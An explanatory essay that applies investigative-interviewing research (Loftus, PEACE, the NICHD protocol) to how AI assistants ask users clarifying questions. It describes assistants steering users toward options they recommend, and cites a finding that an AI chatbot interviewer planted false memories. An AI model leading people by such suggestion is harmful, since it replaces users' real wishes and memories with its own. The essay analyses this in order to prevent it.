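# Asking users what they want without creating the preference: what AI assistants can learn from investigative interviewing

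## What goes wrong when an assistant's question supplies the answer?

AI assistants are programs that use large language models to carry out tasks people describe in ordinary words, such as drafting a letter, planning a trip or changing a piece of software. Before or during a task, an assistant may ask the user a clarifying question about their goal. By 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and GitHub had all given their assistants a dedicated tool for asking such questions, usually with a short list of answers to pick from. Police have long faced a similar risk of supplying the answer when they question witnesses. Their methods for questioning witnesses, known as investigative interviewing, are largely an attempt to prevent this.

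Suppose a user asks an assistant for help planning his mother's 70th birthday. The assistant replies, "Rooftop party (Recommended), garden party or restaurant?" The user picks the first, and the assistant starts looking for rooftop venues.

The transcript shows only that he chose the rooftop, and there are at least four possible explanations. He may have wanted a rooftop ever since his mother admired one at a cousin's wedding, in which case the question revealed his preference and saved him some typing. Or the question may have informed him: he never knew that ordinary people could hire a rooftop for an evening, and on learning it he remembered how much she likes a view. Or he may have vaguely pictured lunch at home, seen that the assistant recommended something else, assumed it had a reason, and gone along. Psychologists call this tendency to agree with whatever someone proposes acquiescence.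 Or he may have had no view about the venue and clicked the first item, and by the weekend he is telling his sister how much their mother will enjoy the skyline. In that case the question created a sincere preference for the rooftop, and it would have done the same for the garden if the garden had carried the label.

A manufactured preference is one that a person states, or comes to hold, because of how someone asked a question rather than because of anything the person learned about the options. When a user agrees only to be polite, the preference exists only in the answer, but the question can also create a preference that the user goes on to hold, which is a produced wish. People often form preferences while they are choosing (researchers call these constructed preferences, and dispute how much of a preference exists beforehand). A new preference based on a new fact is not manufactured,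 and it may be better than the one it replaced.

The record doesn't distinguish the four histories, because they differ in what the user would have done if the assistant had asked differently and in what he wants later.

| What the question did | Would he name a rooftop if the assistant had only said "Tell me what you have in mind"? | Would he pick it with "(Recommended)" on the garden party instead? | Does he want it a week later? |
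|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed a wish | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Informed him | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drew agreement | No | No | No |
| Produced a wish | No | No | Yes |

Real cases are less clear than the table suggests. A user can have a wish but not think of it until he sees it in a list, so leaving it out of his answer to an open prompt does not prove that he lacked it. Moving the label is also an imperfect test, because a recommendation can carry information. If the assistant had checked the guest list, the prices and the usual weather, "(Recommended)" would reflect facts the user would want to weigh, and following it would be sensible. In the example, the assistant knew only the occasion and the mother's age, and the user could not tell from the label how little the recommendation was based on.

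### Why assistants ask, and what a wrong answer costs

A request like this one doesn't specify the date, the guests, the budget, the place, whether the party is a surprise, or whether the mother wants one at all. Just five open details with three plausible values each allow 3⁵ = 243 different plans. The assistant has to guess among them or ask, and one answered three-way question cuts the 243 to 81. The companies justify their question tools in roughly these terms. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle approvals and user input* explains that questions help its assistant Claude match the user's preferences "rather than guessing". Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* gives the same reason for letting Gemini CLI, a coding assistant, present options.

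A wrong guess does more damage the more the assistant builds on it before anyone notices. Correcting the venue in a first draft of the invitation means changing one line, but once the user has paid a deposit and sent forty invitations, it takes money and an apology to everyone invited. Coding assistants can waste even more work. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) describes jobs for OpenAI's coding assistant Codex that involve hours of computing and changes to many files. It therefore makes sense to ask early, as Copilot does in the planning mode GitHub (2026) announced, where it asks questions before writing any code.

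The calculation above assumes that the user's answer is true. If he merely went along with the rooftop, the assistant has ruled out 162 plans, and the one he would have liked best may be among them. A wrong guess rules out just as many, but if the assistant tells him it guessed, he can see whose choice it was and may object when the plan comes back. If he instead agreed to a rooftop that the assistant's question suggested, the choice appears to be his, and he may be slower to challenge it. The assistant, also treating the choice as his, will go on to find a building with a lift, a cover in case of rain and a caterer willing to carry food up six floors. A question that supplies its own answer can therefore leave both worse off than an openly stated guess, because each thinks the other has settled the matter.

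### Five kinds of question

Police interviewers face a similar problem. They need details that only another person can supply, but they often arrive with a theory, and a careless question can suggest that theory to the witness. Researchers can test which questions distort witnesses' reports by staging an event, filming it and comparing the reports with the film. Police forces have redesigned their interviewing methods in response to this evidence.

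The same research provides names for different types of question. In *Beyond Field Studies*, Pérez-Cano, Prieto Redín and colleagues (2026) had interviewers question 123 children about a play session and sorted every question by type. They took their categories from work on the NICHD Protocol, the interview guide of the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development. These categories also fit questions about a birthday fairly well.

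| Type | What it does | Birthday example |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Asks for a free account without naming any content | "Tell me what you have in mind." |
| Cued invitation | Asks openly for more about something the user has mentioned | "You said her old colleagues might come. Tell me more about that." |
| Directive question | Asks who, what, when, where or how about a detail the user has mentioned | "How many colleagues would that be?" |
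| Option-posing question | Asks for a yes or no, or for a choice among alternatives the assistant supplies | "Lunch or dinner?" |
| Leading question (also called suggestive) | Signals an expected answer, or assumes something the user has not said | "What is the budget for the band?", when nobody has mentioned a band |

How a question is classified depends on the conversation so far as well as on the wording. In an example from Pérez-Cano and colleagues, "What color was the pencil?" is a directive question if the child has already mentioned a pencil. Otherwise it is suggestive, because answering it means accepting that there was a pencil. To check whether a question is leading, an assistant therefore has to compare it with what the user has already said.

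The pencil example also shows that a question can be open and still leading. "How would you like to decorate the rooftop?" lets the user describe any decorations he likes, but it assumes the party will be on a rooftop. Even "Tell me about the party you're planning" assumes a party, when he has mentioned only a birthday.

A closed question need not lead. "Is it a surprise, or does she know about it?" allows only two answers, but together they cover the possibilities, and the wording favours neither. "Will any of the guests need a lift?" goes a little further by raising something the user has not mentioned, but it does not assume that anyone will need one, whereas the question about the band's budget assumes there will be a band. Pérez-Cano and colleagues make a similar distinction in their examples, classing "Did he give you the pencil?" as option-posing because the child can say no.

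This line is not perfectly sharp. Their written definition of a suggestive question also includes questions that introduce information the child has not mentioned, and read strictly, it would cover many yes-or-no questions. For an assistant, a more practical test is whether the user can answer truthfully without first correcting the question.

The rooftop question does badly by that test. It is an option-posing question, and it leads in two ways. "(Recommended)" signals the expected answer. All three options also assume a gathering at some venue, and removing the label or shuffling the order would not fix that. If the mother would rather take a train to the town where she grew up, none of the options fits, and her son has to reject the question's premise before he can answer.

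### How current products ask

How easily a user can do that depends on the format. Anthropic's tool for asking users questions is called AskUserQuestion. Claude calls it when a task has several valid approaches, and work stops until the user replies. Each call contains one to four questions, each with two to four options, and each option has a label and a description. In some apps an option can also include a preview, such as a mock-up of a page layout, which is about as clear an example of informing the user as these tools provide. The format doesn't allow questions without options, so Claude has to write an open-ended question as ordinary text in the conversation, or the app's developer has to build a different tool.

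Anthropic concedes in the guide that the options "won't always cover what users want" and advises developers to add an "Other" choice that accepts typed text. In an app that an outside developer builds on Claude, whether users get that choice depends on the developer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding assistant, it appears automatically, according to the blogger jianliao in *Structured Input Showdown*. By November 2026 Anthropic had also documented a way for an app to let the user dismiss the whole set of questions and type a general reply, which Claude receives in place of the list of answers. This matters when what the user wants to say doesn't answer the question. A user asked to choose a venue may want to say "She hates parties", and an "Other" box under a list of venues is an odd place to type that.

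OpenAI built the recommendation into the format of Codex's question tool. *Feat*, Rao's code change of 19 January 2026 that introduced the tool, instructs the model to "put the recommended option first" and to add "(Recommended)" to its label. The model may offer two or three options, each with a short sentence on what choosing it would entail. If the question is free-form, the model must give no options, so Codex could say "Tell me what you have in mind" through its tool, while Claude could not do so through its own. The wording of these instructions comes from a third-party copy of OpenAI's code, and OpenAI may have revised it since. OpenAI's documentation, *Codex App Server*, describes the tool as experimental, with one to three short questions and a setting that adds a free-form option. *Refine request_user_input TUI interactions and option UX*, Cunningham's change to Codex from the same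 month, added support for "Other/None" answers and for notes that the user can attach to a choice.

Claude Code may work under nearly the same rule. A *source dump of claude code* contains an instruction to place a recommended option first and give it the same label. This is weaker evidence than the rest because the dump is unofficial and Anthropic's guide for developers has no such rule. If the text is genuine, it differs slightly from OpenAI's because it applies only if the model recommends something, whereas the January wording for Codex assumes that one of the options is recommended.

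Most of these products thus allow a free-text answer, but giving one takes more work than choosing from the list. In the pre-release versions of Codex from September 2026 that Vaughan describes, pressing a number key submits a listed answer at once, while users have to type out an answer of their own. They can also skip a question. In an earlier post, Vaughan (2026) says one benefit of suggested answers is that they leave less room for unstructured text. This helps software that has to process the reply, but it makes it harder to find out what somebody wants, since an unexpected wish might appear only in the unstructured text. Designers can instead ask a free-form question without suggesting answers. LangChain, a company that makes building blocks for AI applications, includes this as a separate question type alongside two multiple-choice types in *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*, its instructions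 for a similar tool.

Recommending an option makes sense in programming, where these tools are most common. Somebody choosing a database may know less about the trade-offs than the model does, and can learn from a recommendation that comes with a reason. But option lists have spread well beyond programming. MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Can Now Create Interactive Visuals Directly in Conversations* (2026) reported in March that Claude could ask people multiple-choice questions in ordinary conversations instead of asking them to type, and Anthropic's help pages give planning a trip as an example. The birthday question combines that everyday setting with the label from the coding tools. Here the user has the relevant knowledge, because he has known his mother all his life, and the assistant needs to get it from him before it has much basis for a recommendation.

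## How can a question change what a person reports or remembers?

In the early 1970s, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus began showing students films of traffic accidents and asking them what they had seen, changing a word or two in the questions from one group to the next. The groups had watched the same films, so any difference in their answers probably came from the wording.

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of crashes. After each film the students wrote their own account and then answered specific questions, including one about speed. Nine students were asked "About how fast were the cars going when they hit each other?", and the rest were asked the same question with one of four other verbs. The average estimate was 31.8 mph with "contacted", 34.0 with "hit", 38.1 with "bumped", 39.3 with "collided" and 40.8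 with "smashed into". Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds. The students put the 20 mph crash at 37.7 mph and the two 40 mph crashes at 39.7 and 36.1, so changing the verb moved their estimates more than doubling the real speed did. People who can hardly judge speed are easily influenced by a hint in the question.

In a second experiment, 150 students watched a film of a pile-up. Fifty were then asked the speed question with the verb "smashed", fifty were asked it with "hit", and fifty were not asked about speed. A week later, all of them answered ten more questions, including whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none. Sixteen of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of those not asked about speed. Loftus and Palmer accepted that students unsure whether to say 30 or 40 mph might simply have chosen based on the verb,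 which could explain the speed estimates. But they thought the answers about glass suggested that what people see and what they learn afterwards can merge into one memory, and that people then cannot tell which part came from where.

The speed result has not held up well. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, showed a brief accident video to 1,204 people and found no overall difference in speed estimates between "smashed" and "hit", or between "smashed" and "contacted". When their participants judged how fast cars were going in an imaginary accident, however, they estimated about 61 mph for "smashed" and about 45 mph for "hit". Holmes and colleagues also list failed replications from 1978, 1988 and 2021. In an exploratory analysis, they found that the verb had less effect on people who had written longer descriptions of the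 accident beforehand. This is a hint at best, because writing a description rather than listing countries and capitals did not change the verb's effect.

They did not repeat the week-later test for broken glass. The psychologist Rolf Zwaan, who is preparing a replication in about 20 languages, reports in *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope* that Loftus now recalls that the students may have heard glass breaking. If so, some of the sixteen were combining a real sound with the word "smashed", which is less surprising than reporting broken glass because of the verb alone.

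### Questions that take something for granted

Questions that assume something the witness never saw are better evidence that questions can mislead than the "smashed" experiment is. The question about the band's budget makes this kind of assumption, because it presumes a band. Even the word "the" can introduce one. *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) describes an experiment by Loftus and Guido Zanni in which 100 students answered 22 questions about a filmed accident. Half the students read "Did you see a broken headlight?" and the other half read "Did you see the broken headlight?", which implies that there was one and asks only whether the witness noticed it. Five other questions differed in the same way. Students who read "the" were more likely to report having seen the object, whether or not it had been in the film.

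Loftus then looked at how such questions affect later answers. In one experiment, 150 students watched a film of an accident and answered a question about the speed of a white sports car. For half of them, the question mentioned the car passing "the barn", though the film showed no barn. A week later, 17.3% of that half said they had seen one, against 2.7% of the others. In another experiment, students watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class, and then read a question about the leader of either "the four" or "the twelve" demonstrators. A week later, the students who had read "four" remembered 6.40 demonstrators on average, and those who had read "twelve" remembered 8.85. Only one in ten gave the exact number from the question, so most were not simply repeating it, and the difference remained when Loftus left out those who gave that number.

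Her last experiment matters most for designing clarifying questions because it compares asking about a thing with assuming it was there. Three groups of 50 students watched a film and answered questions about it immediately afterwards. A week later, all three groups answered the same five questions about objects that had not been in the film.

| What the students read straight after the film | False "yes" answers a week later |
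|---|---|
| Nothing about the object | 8.4% |
| "Did you see a school bus in the film?" | 15.6% |
| "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" | 29.2% |

Asking a question that assumed there was a bus clearly did more harm than asking whether there was one. It is less clear whether the plain question did any harm. The rate of false answers was 15.6% with the plain question and 8.4% with no question, a difference that was not statistically significant. But groups of 50 are small, and the plain question led to more false answers than no question for all five objects. A neutral yes-or-no question may therefore do slight harm simply by bringing the thing up.

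Loftus also reports that a question's wording can change what people say about their own lives. She interviewed 40 people who believed they were taking part in market research on headache products, and asked how many other products they had tried. Those given "1? 2? 3?" as examples claimed 3.3 on average, while those given "1? 5? 10?" claimed 5.2. People asked if they got headaches "frequently" reported 2.2 a week, while those asked if they got them "occasionally" reported 0.7. They had probably never counted their headaches, and the question gave them an idea of what a normal answer would be.

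### Did the memory change, or only the report?

When misleading information received after an event gets into a person's report of it, psychologists call the error the misinformation effect. The term doesn't specify the cause of the error. A witness who reports a barn may now remember one, or he may have no memory of one and be relying on the questioner, who seemed to know. There is a similar difference between the son who came to want the rooftop and the son who only went along with it.

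*The Fate of Memory* (Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar, 1985) distinguishes a memory, which is the trace stored in the mind, from a report, which is what a person says or does in a test. Experimenters observe only reports. The paper was a reply to Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza, who had used this distinction to attack ten years of research. In their version of the usual experiment, people saw slides of a maintenance man using, for example, a hammer, then read an account that called it either a screwdriver or just "a tool". In the standard final test, people chose between hammer and screwdriver, and those who had been misled chose the hammer less often than the others.

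McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) pointed out that this would happen even if the misleading text had changed nobody's memory. Some people never noticed the hammer on the slide, so they answer from the text. Others remember both the hammer and the screwdriver in the text, but trust the experimenter over their own memory. So they removed the screwdriver from the test and had participants choose between the hammer and a wrench, which they had neither seen nor read about. Whatever they have read, people who remember the hammer will pick it and people who never noticed it will guess, so only damage to the memory of the hammer should lower the score.

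An invented example shows the strengths and weaknesses of this modified test. In it, 40 of 100 witnesses noticed the hammer. Of the misled witnesses who have no memory of it, half recall the screwdriver from the text and choose it if the test offers it, while everyone else who doesn't remember the hammer guesses.

| | Correct out of 100, hammer or screwdriver | Correct out of 100, hammer or wrench |
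|---|---|---|
| Not misled | 70 | 70 |
| Misled, all 40 memories intact | 55 | 70 |
| Misled, 20 of the 40 memories gone | 40 | 60 |

The standard test shows a 15-point drop even when every memory is intact, which is what McCloskey and Zaragoza objected to. But the modified test is not very sensitive to memory loss. If the text erases half the memories of the hammer, the score falls by only ten points, because people who have lost the memory still guess right half the time.

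McCloskey and Zaragoza ran six experiments with the modified test, found no significant difference, and concluded that they had no evidence of damage to memory. But their participants' scores, tabulated in *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect* (Payne, Toglia and Anastasi, 1994), averaged slightly lower for misled items (71.5% correct) than for the rest (74.5%). Payne and colleagues also pooled 44 comparisons from studies that had used the modified test. Thirty of these had shown no significant effect individually, but the pooled results showed a small one, with 71.7% correct after misleading information and 75.8% without it. This gap is close to the one in McCloskey and Zaragoza's data, so they probably missed a small effect rather than showed that there was none. The pooled effect may be somewhat too high because, as Payne and colleagues note, researchers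 may have been reluctant to publish results that went the other way.

In their reply, Loftus and colleagues also objected that a choice between two tools cannot reveal a memory that blends them. In earlier experiments, Loftus had shown people a green car, later told some of them that it was blue, and asked them to pick its colour from a wheel of 30 strips. Many of the misled people chose a bluish green. Loftus and colleagues conceded that someone who remembered both colours might deliberately choose one in between, but they were convinced otherwise because people stood so firmly by the blended colour. However, people can be just as firm about a guess.

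They made a larger concession about a test in which people spread points over four tools according to how sure they were of each. On this more sensitive test, misled people did worse even when the suggested tool was not on the list, but the effect was much smaller than on the standard test. The researchers accepted that a good part of the usual effect came from people who had never taken in the original detail.

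In the most recent evidence, too, a wish to go along explains only part of the effect. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, including Loftus, repeated one of her 1978 experiments online in *The misinformation effect* (2026), using a car accident filmed inside a video game and false statements about a traffic sign from a supposed fellow witness. Misled people named the right sign less often. When the test offered four signs and people bet points on their answers, the effect shrank but did not disappear. In a third experiment, the effect vanished when people met the misleading version before the true one. This fits the idea that later information overwrites earlier information or blocks access to it, although Wiechert and colleagues caution that the change of order might have produced the result in some other way.

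Overwriting cannot fully explain the effect of misinformation, because warnings reduce it. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), a review of fifty years of this research, cites a meta-analysis by Blank and Launay in which a warning given after the misinformation cut its effect by nearly half. Since a warning cannot restore a memory that no longer exists, many of the misled people must still have been able to remember the original detail, or at least to tell that they had only read about the false one.

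Stronger suggestion can lead people to remember whole events that never happened. In the best-known study, Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell (1995) interviewed people several times about being lost in a shopping mall as children, a story the researchers had made up with a relative's help. About a quarter came to remember all or part of it. Critics have since argued that many such accounts might be assembled from real events. The 2025 review responds that we would expect false memories to form this way.

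McCloskey and Zaragoza's explanation is reassuring about memory, but it should not reassure designers of AI assistants much. A user who hasn't thought about the venue is like a witness who never noticed the tool, and either may accept a suggested detail. A witness who accepts a false detail is wrong about the tool, but it is harder to say whether a user who accepts a suggested venue is wrong about anything.

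### Why people go along

Gísli Gudjonsson and Noel Clark (1986) developed a model to explain why people accept suggestions in police interviews. In the model, a person being questioned has to work out both the answer and how to deal with the questioner. He is likely to accept a suggestion if he is uncertain of the answer, trusts the questioner to be asking in good faith, and believes that he ought to know. He can resist more easily if any of these conditions is missing. For example, a suspicious witness looks for a trick in the question, and a witness who isn't ashamed of gaps in his memory can say "I don't know".

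All three conditions hold in the birthday conversation. The son has no clear venue in mind, he assumes the assistant recommended the rooftop for a reason, and the list of three venues implies that anyone planning a party should be able to choose among them. An assistant can easily address the third condition by making "I haven't thought about it" an acceptable answer.

The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale (1984) separately measures a person's tendency to accept misleading questions and to change answers under pressure from the questioner. The examiner reads out a short story, has the person retell it, and asks 20 questions, 15 of them misleading. The number of misleading questions the person accepts is the "yield" score. The examiner then firmly tells the person, however well they did, that they made a number of errors and must try to be more accurate. The examiner repeats all 20 questions,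 and the number of answers that change is the "shift" score. A person who takes questions at face value may yield often but keep the same answers under pressure, while someone who accepts none of the misleading questions may still abandon correct answers when criticized. Both scores are based on what people report, so neither can show whether a memory has changed.

Expert witnesses have used the scale in court to argue that a particular person was or was not suggestible. In the 2025 review, Loftus and colleagues doubt that it supports such conclusions, because people who are suggestible in one kind of test are not reliably suggestible in another. In one experiment they cite, misleading information convinced some viewers that a can of Coke had been a Pepsi, but those viewers were not especially prone to errors in two other popular tests of false memory. A score based on a story read aloud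 may therefore be a poor guide to how the same person would answer a detective.

### Praise, disappointment and interviewers with a theory

Experiments with children show how much a questioner's reactions can add to the effect of suggestive wording. Sena Garven, James Wood and colleagues (1998) took their techniques from transcripts of the McMartin Preschool case, in which interviewers had pressed young children for accounts of abuse. The case was prosecuted in California in the 1980s and ended without a conviction. In the experiment, a man visited a nursery and read the children a story. A week later, interviewers asked the children, who were between three and six, about misdeeds he had not committed. Children who were asked only suggestive questions agreed with 17% of the false accusations. The figure was 58% among children whose interviewers also praised them for accusing the man, showed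 disappointment at denials and mentioned what other children had supposedly said.

That experiment combined several techniques. Garven, Wood and Roy Malpass (2000) tested two of them separately with 120 children aged five to seven. Telling a child what others had said made little difference. Praise for "yes" and mild disappointment at "no" raised the share of false accusations from 12% to 35%. For fantastic claims, such as the visitor having taken the child away from school in a helicopter, the share rose from 5% to 52%. Without this feedback, nearly all the children knew there had been no helicopter, so praise can change a report even when the person is hardly uncertain. Gudjonsson and Clark's model would not lead us to expect this. The children kept to their accusations in a second interview without any praise. This doesn't show that they had come to believe them, since a child may also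 stick to a story because he has already told it.

An assistant that replies "Great choice!" to one answer and lists problems with another does something similar, but milder. Adults may well be harder to influence than five-year-olds, but these experiments cannot show whether they are.

Stephen Ceci and Maggie Bruck, psychologists who study child witnesses, trace many leading questions to interviewer bias, in which the interviewer settles on one account of what happened, asks questions that could confirm it, and does not follow up answers that point elsewhere. In an experiment they describe in *Jeopardy in the Courtroom* (1995), preschool children played a game similar to Simon Says, and a month later a social worker asked them about it. She had a one-page report of what might have happened, which contained errors for some children. Nobody told her to mislead the children, but 34% of the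 three- and four-year-olds and 18% of the five- and six-year-olds confirmed at least one event that she wrongly believed had taken place.

This result suggests that rules about wording are not enough. An interviewer with one theory can avoid every forbidden phrase and still ask only about what the theory predicts. An assistant that has already settled on a rooftop party might ask "How many guests?", "Will anyone need a lift?" and "Do you want a cover in case of rain?" Each question is fair, but none gives the son a chance to say that his mother dislikes parties.

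### Who is more suggestible, and when?

Most experiments on the misinformation effect used ordinary adults, many of them students, so the effect is not limited to children or to people under police pressure. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies with 59,079 participants, puts the average effect at 0.735 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average misled person does worse than about 77% of people who received no misinformation. But the individual effects have a spread of about 0.83 standard deviations, which is larger than the average, and the meta-analysis concludes that the term "misinformation effect" may cover several related phenomena. So no single figure from this literature can predict how often a particular question will mislead someone.

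Time is one of the clearest factors in whether people accept a false suggestion, according to Loftus and colleagues' 2025 review. As the memory of an event fades, people become less able to notice that a suggestion contradicts it. Repetition also matters. Viewers of a burglary film accepted false details more readily when the questions had contained them three times rather than once. So does a person's state during the event. People who went without sleep before seeing a crime on slides were more open to false details later. Military personnel who had endured a harsh 30-minute interrogation in training accepted misinformation about it, including about who had questioned them. The findings on alcohol conflict. In one experiment, people who were drunk when they saw a theft and sober when questioned a week later accepted more suggestions, but a meta-analysis found that drinking did not significantly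 increase the number of inaccurate details people recalled. The false detail can come from a news report, another witness or, as Chan and colleagues found in 2024, an AI chatbot that conducts the interview.

Young children and older adults are more susceptible to misinformation than young adults, and in a study of Chinese students, those with higher intelligence scores resisted it somewhat better. Even people who can recall events in their own lives from decades ago in extraordinary detail accepted misleading information from researchers as often as everyone else. An assistant therefore could not safely reserve careful questions for users who seem easily led, even if it could identify them.

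## What did police forces change in the way they ask questions?

Police forces had to change how interviewers behaved, because almost anyone can accept a false suggestion and picking out suggestible witnesses could not solve the problem. They made this change only after a series of scandals forced them to.

In England the scandals were about confessions. In 1975 courts relied heavily on confessions to convict the Guildford Four and the Birmingham Six of IRA pub bombings, and the Court of Appeal overturned the convictions in 1989 and 1991. According to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, officers in those years had no formal training in interviewing and learned by watching experienced colleagues, who often considered an interview successful if it ended in a confession.

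Before the appeals succeeded, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had obliged forces in England and Wales to record interviews with suspects. The tapes let researchers study in depth, for the first time, what officers did. A Home Office study published in 1992 found serious faults in more than a third of the interviews, including poor preparation and an assumption of guilt. In the same year, police officers and academics drew up a new interviewing model called PEACE. Forces began a large-scale training programme in 1993, according to Schollum's *Investigative interviewing* (2005), a literature review for New Zealand Police. The forces also stopped using the word "interrogation".

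The other scandals, including the McMartin case, concerned the questioning of children about sexual abuse. Lamb, Orbach and colleagues (2007), in *A structured forensic interview protocol improves the quality and informativeness*, list highly publicised cases in five American states, Norway, New Zealand and Britain, and conclude that bad interviewing appears to have contaminated the children's testimony in many of them. Such contamination may send an innocent adult to prison. It may also lead a court to disbelieve a child who was abused, because nobody can separate what the child remembered from what the interviewer suggested.

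### PEACE, stage by stage

The letters stand for planning and preparation, engage and explain, account, closure, and evaluation. The current official guidance for England and Wales is the College of Policing's *Investigative interviewing* (2013, last updated in 2022).

**Planning and preparation.** The interviewer reviews what the police already know, what is missing and what the interview is for. The danger is tunnel vision, which is much the same as the interviewer bias that Ceci and Bruck described. The United Nations' *Manual on Investigative Interviewing for Criminal Investigation* (2024), which builds on PEACE, gives the example of a patrol officer who sees a man carrying a large television out of a townhouse. The officer knows the owner, and this is a different man. It looks like theft, but the man may have just moved in, the officer may have mixed up the houses, or the owner may have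 sold him the television or asked him to get it repaired. The officer should therefore plan questions that distinguish between these explanations: who the man is, what he was doing with the television, whether he lives there, and whether he has any lawful connection with the owner. The questions are useful even if he is a thief, because he will find it harder to offer an innocent explanation in court after an officer has already asked him for one.

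The social worker in Ceci and Bruck's experiment had one partly false report and no list of other possible explanations. An interviewer who has to write down several explanations has at least some reason to ask about more than one.

**Engage and explain.** The interviewer explains why the person is there and what the interview will cover, promises not to interrupt, and asks for as much detail as possible. In ordinary conversation, people keep their answers short by leaving out whatever they think the other person doesn't need. A witness who does this in a police interview may leave out something important, and the interviewer then has to ask about it, which risks suggesting the answer. The United Nations therefore advises interviewers to ask for everything, including things that seem irrelevant, and to make clear that people can ask about any question they don't understand.

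**Account.** The interviewer begins with an invitation such as "Tell me what happened" and then listens, allowing pauses and saying only "mm mm" or "What happened next?" This keeps the interviewer's version of events from replacing the witness's. The United Nations warns that even "Right" may sound like approval and "Really?" like doubt. Once the witness has finished, the interviewer divides the account into topics and takes them one at a time, starting each with open prompts before asking who, what, when and where.

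The College of Policing gives practical reasons for avoiding option-posing questions. Someone asked whether a car was an estate or a saloon may guess, or may just say "yes" without making clear which. If the question offers only dark blue and light blue, neither option is right for a medium blue car. The College treats leading questions as a last resort. One of its examples is "What did he look like?", which suggests a man when the witness has mentioned only a person.

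Interviewers leave challenges until last. If the account conflicts with other evidence, they ask the person to explain the conflict. They avoid revealing that evidence too early, because the person may then repeat what they just heard from the police.

At **closure**, the interviewer summarises what the person has said and invites them to correct anything the interviewer misheard or filled in. But a summary is also a statement by someone in authority about what happened, and a poor one can contaminate the account, according to APT's *Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering* (2021), usually called the Méndez Principles. A summary is safest when it stays close to the person's own words and the interviewer clearly wants to hear about mistakes.

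**Evaluation.** After the interview, the interviewer checks how the account fits with the rest of the investigation and what further enquiries are needed. A fluent, detailed account can still be wrong, so this check guards against accepting it just because the interview went well. Interviewers also review their own performance to avoid repeating bad habits in the next interview.

### Helping witnesses remember more

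An interviewer who asks fewer pointed questions may learn less, unless he can help the witness remember more without such questions. The American psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed the cognitive interview in the 1980s for this purpose. It has three main instructions.

The interviewer asks the witness to report everything, however trivial or incomplete. Witnesses don't know which details matter to the police, and a detail that seems pointless may also remind them of another. The interviewer should also tell the witness not to guess and that they may say "I don't know". Schollum includes this in a list of good techniques.

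The interviewer also helps the witness to reinstate the context, which means thinking back to the surroundings and his state of mind at the time. People often recall an event more easily once they have remembered some of the circumstances. The College of Policing suggests asking someone who saw an incident on the way to work how he felt as he got into his car, what he saw as he left the house, and what the weather and traffic were like. The witness has to supply these details himself. Asking him to "think back to the rain" would be leading if the day had been dry.

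Finally, the officer lets the witness lead the conversation. Witnesses tend to expect the officer to lead, so they give a short answer and wait for the next question. The officer explains that the witness should do most of the talking because the witness was there and the officer was not. The officer then asks follow-up questions in the order set by the witness's account rather than by a checklist.

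The full method includes further techniques, such as recalling events in reverse order or from another person's position. Recalling from another person's position seems riskier, since a witness can easily slip from remembering what he saw to imagining what the other person must have seen. The full interview also takes skill. In the training structure that Schollum describes, English forces taught most officers a simpler free-recall interview and kept the advanced version for specialists, who used it mainly with vulnerable, intimidated or especially important witnesses.

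### A script for interviewing children

The NICHD Protocol, from which the five types of question come, gives interviewers structured guidance and sample wording for every phase of the interview. Lamb and colleagues wrote it because interviewers who had received extensive training and knew the recommendations still asked few open questions, and often believed they were following the advice.

The interview begins with ground rules. The interviewer tells the child that she can say "I don't know", "I don't remember" or "I don't understand", and that she should correct the interviewer's mistakes. Children are used to adults who ask questions and expect answers, so the interviewer may also let her practise. *Child forensic interviewing*, a research review from the Department of Justice Canada, gives the example of asking a child for the name of the interviewer's dog, which she cannot know, so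 that she learns it is fine to say so.

The child then gives a practice narrative, describing something recent and neutral, such as a birthday party or what she did yesterday. Most guidance recommends three to seven minutes of this. It shows the child how much detail the interviewer wants. Interviewers who have just practised asking open questions also ask a higher proportion of open questions afterwards.

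The interviewer then raises the main subject as openly as possible, for example with "Tell me what you came to talk to me about today." He becomes more specific only if the child does not bring up the event. After that, he works through the types of question in a fixed order. In this invented example, a boy has said that something happened at the swimming pool.

| Step | Example | What the interviewer contributes |
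|---|---|---|
| Invitation | "Tell me everything that happened at the pool." | Only the topic the boy has raised |
| Cued invitation | "You said the man was shouting. Tell me more about the shouting." | A choice of which detail to pursue |
| Directive question | "Where was the man standing?" | A category, in this case place |
| Option-posing question, late and only if needed | "Was anyone else there?" | A possibility the boy has not mentioned |
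| Return to an open prompt | "You said a lady was there. Tell me what the lady did." | A choice of which detail to pursue |

The first four rows are ordered by how much the interviewer contributes, from least to most. Lamb and colleagues want interviewers to exhaust cued invitations before asking even a harmless-looking "where" question, because a cued invitation lets the child decide what is worth telling. They also found that cues about actions drew out more information than cues about people or objects, so "Tell me more about the shouting" is usually better than "Tell me about the man".

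The interviewer makes one exception to this order, asking straight after the child's first account whether it happened "one time or more than one time". This is an option-posing question, but the interviewer needs the answer early to avoid mixing up separate events, and the two options cover every possibility.

Interviewers can limit the damage a focused question does by returning to an open prompt afterward. If the boy says "yes" to "Was anyone else there?", he may be remembering someone or just being agreeable. If he does remember someone, he can often add details that nobody has suggested when the interviewer asks him to say more. These details aren't proof, since a child can make them up, but they give investigators more to check than a bare "yes".

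Adding a "something else" option is a weaker remedy. The Department of Justice Canada describes experiments in which interviewers asked preschool children questions such as whether a woman wore a baseball hat, a flowered hat or something else. When "something else" was correct, the children chose it only about a third of the time, no more often than chance would predict. Those who chose it could say what the something else was only about half the time, so roughly one child in six reached the right answer. Adults would presumably do better, but an "Other" box may still not make a list of options neutral.

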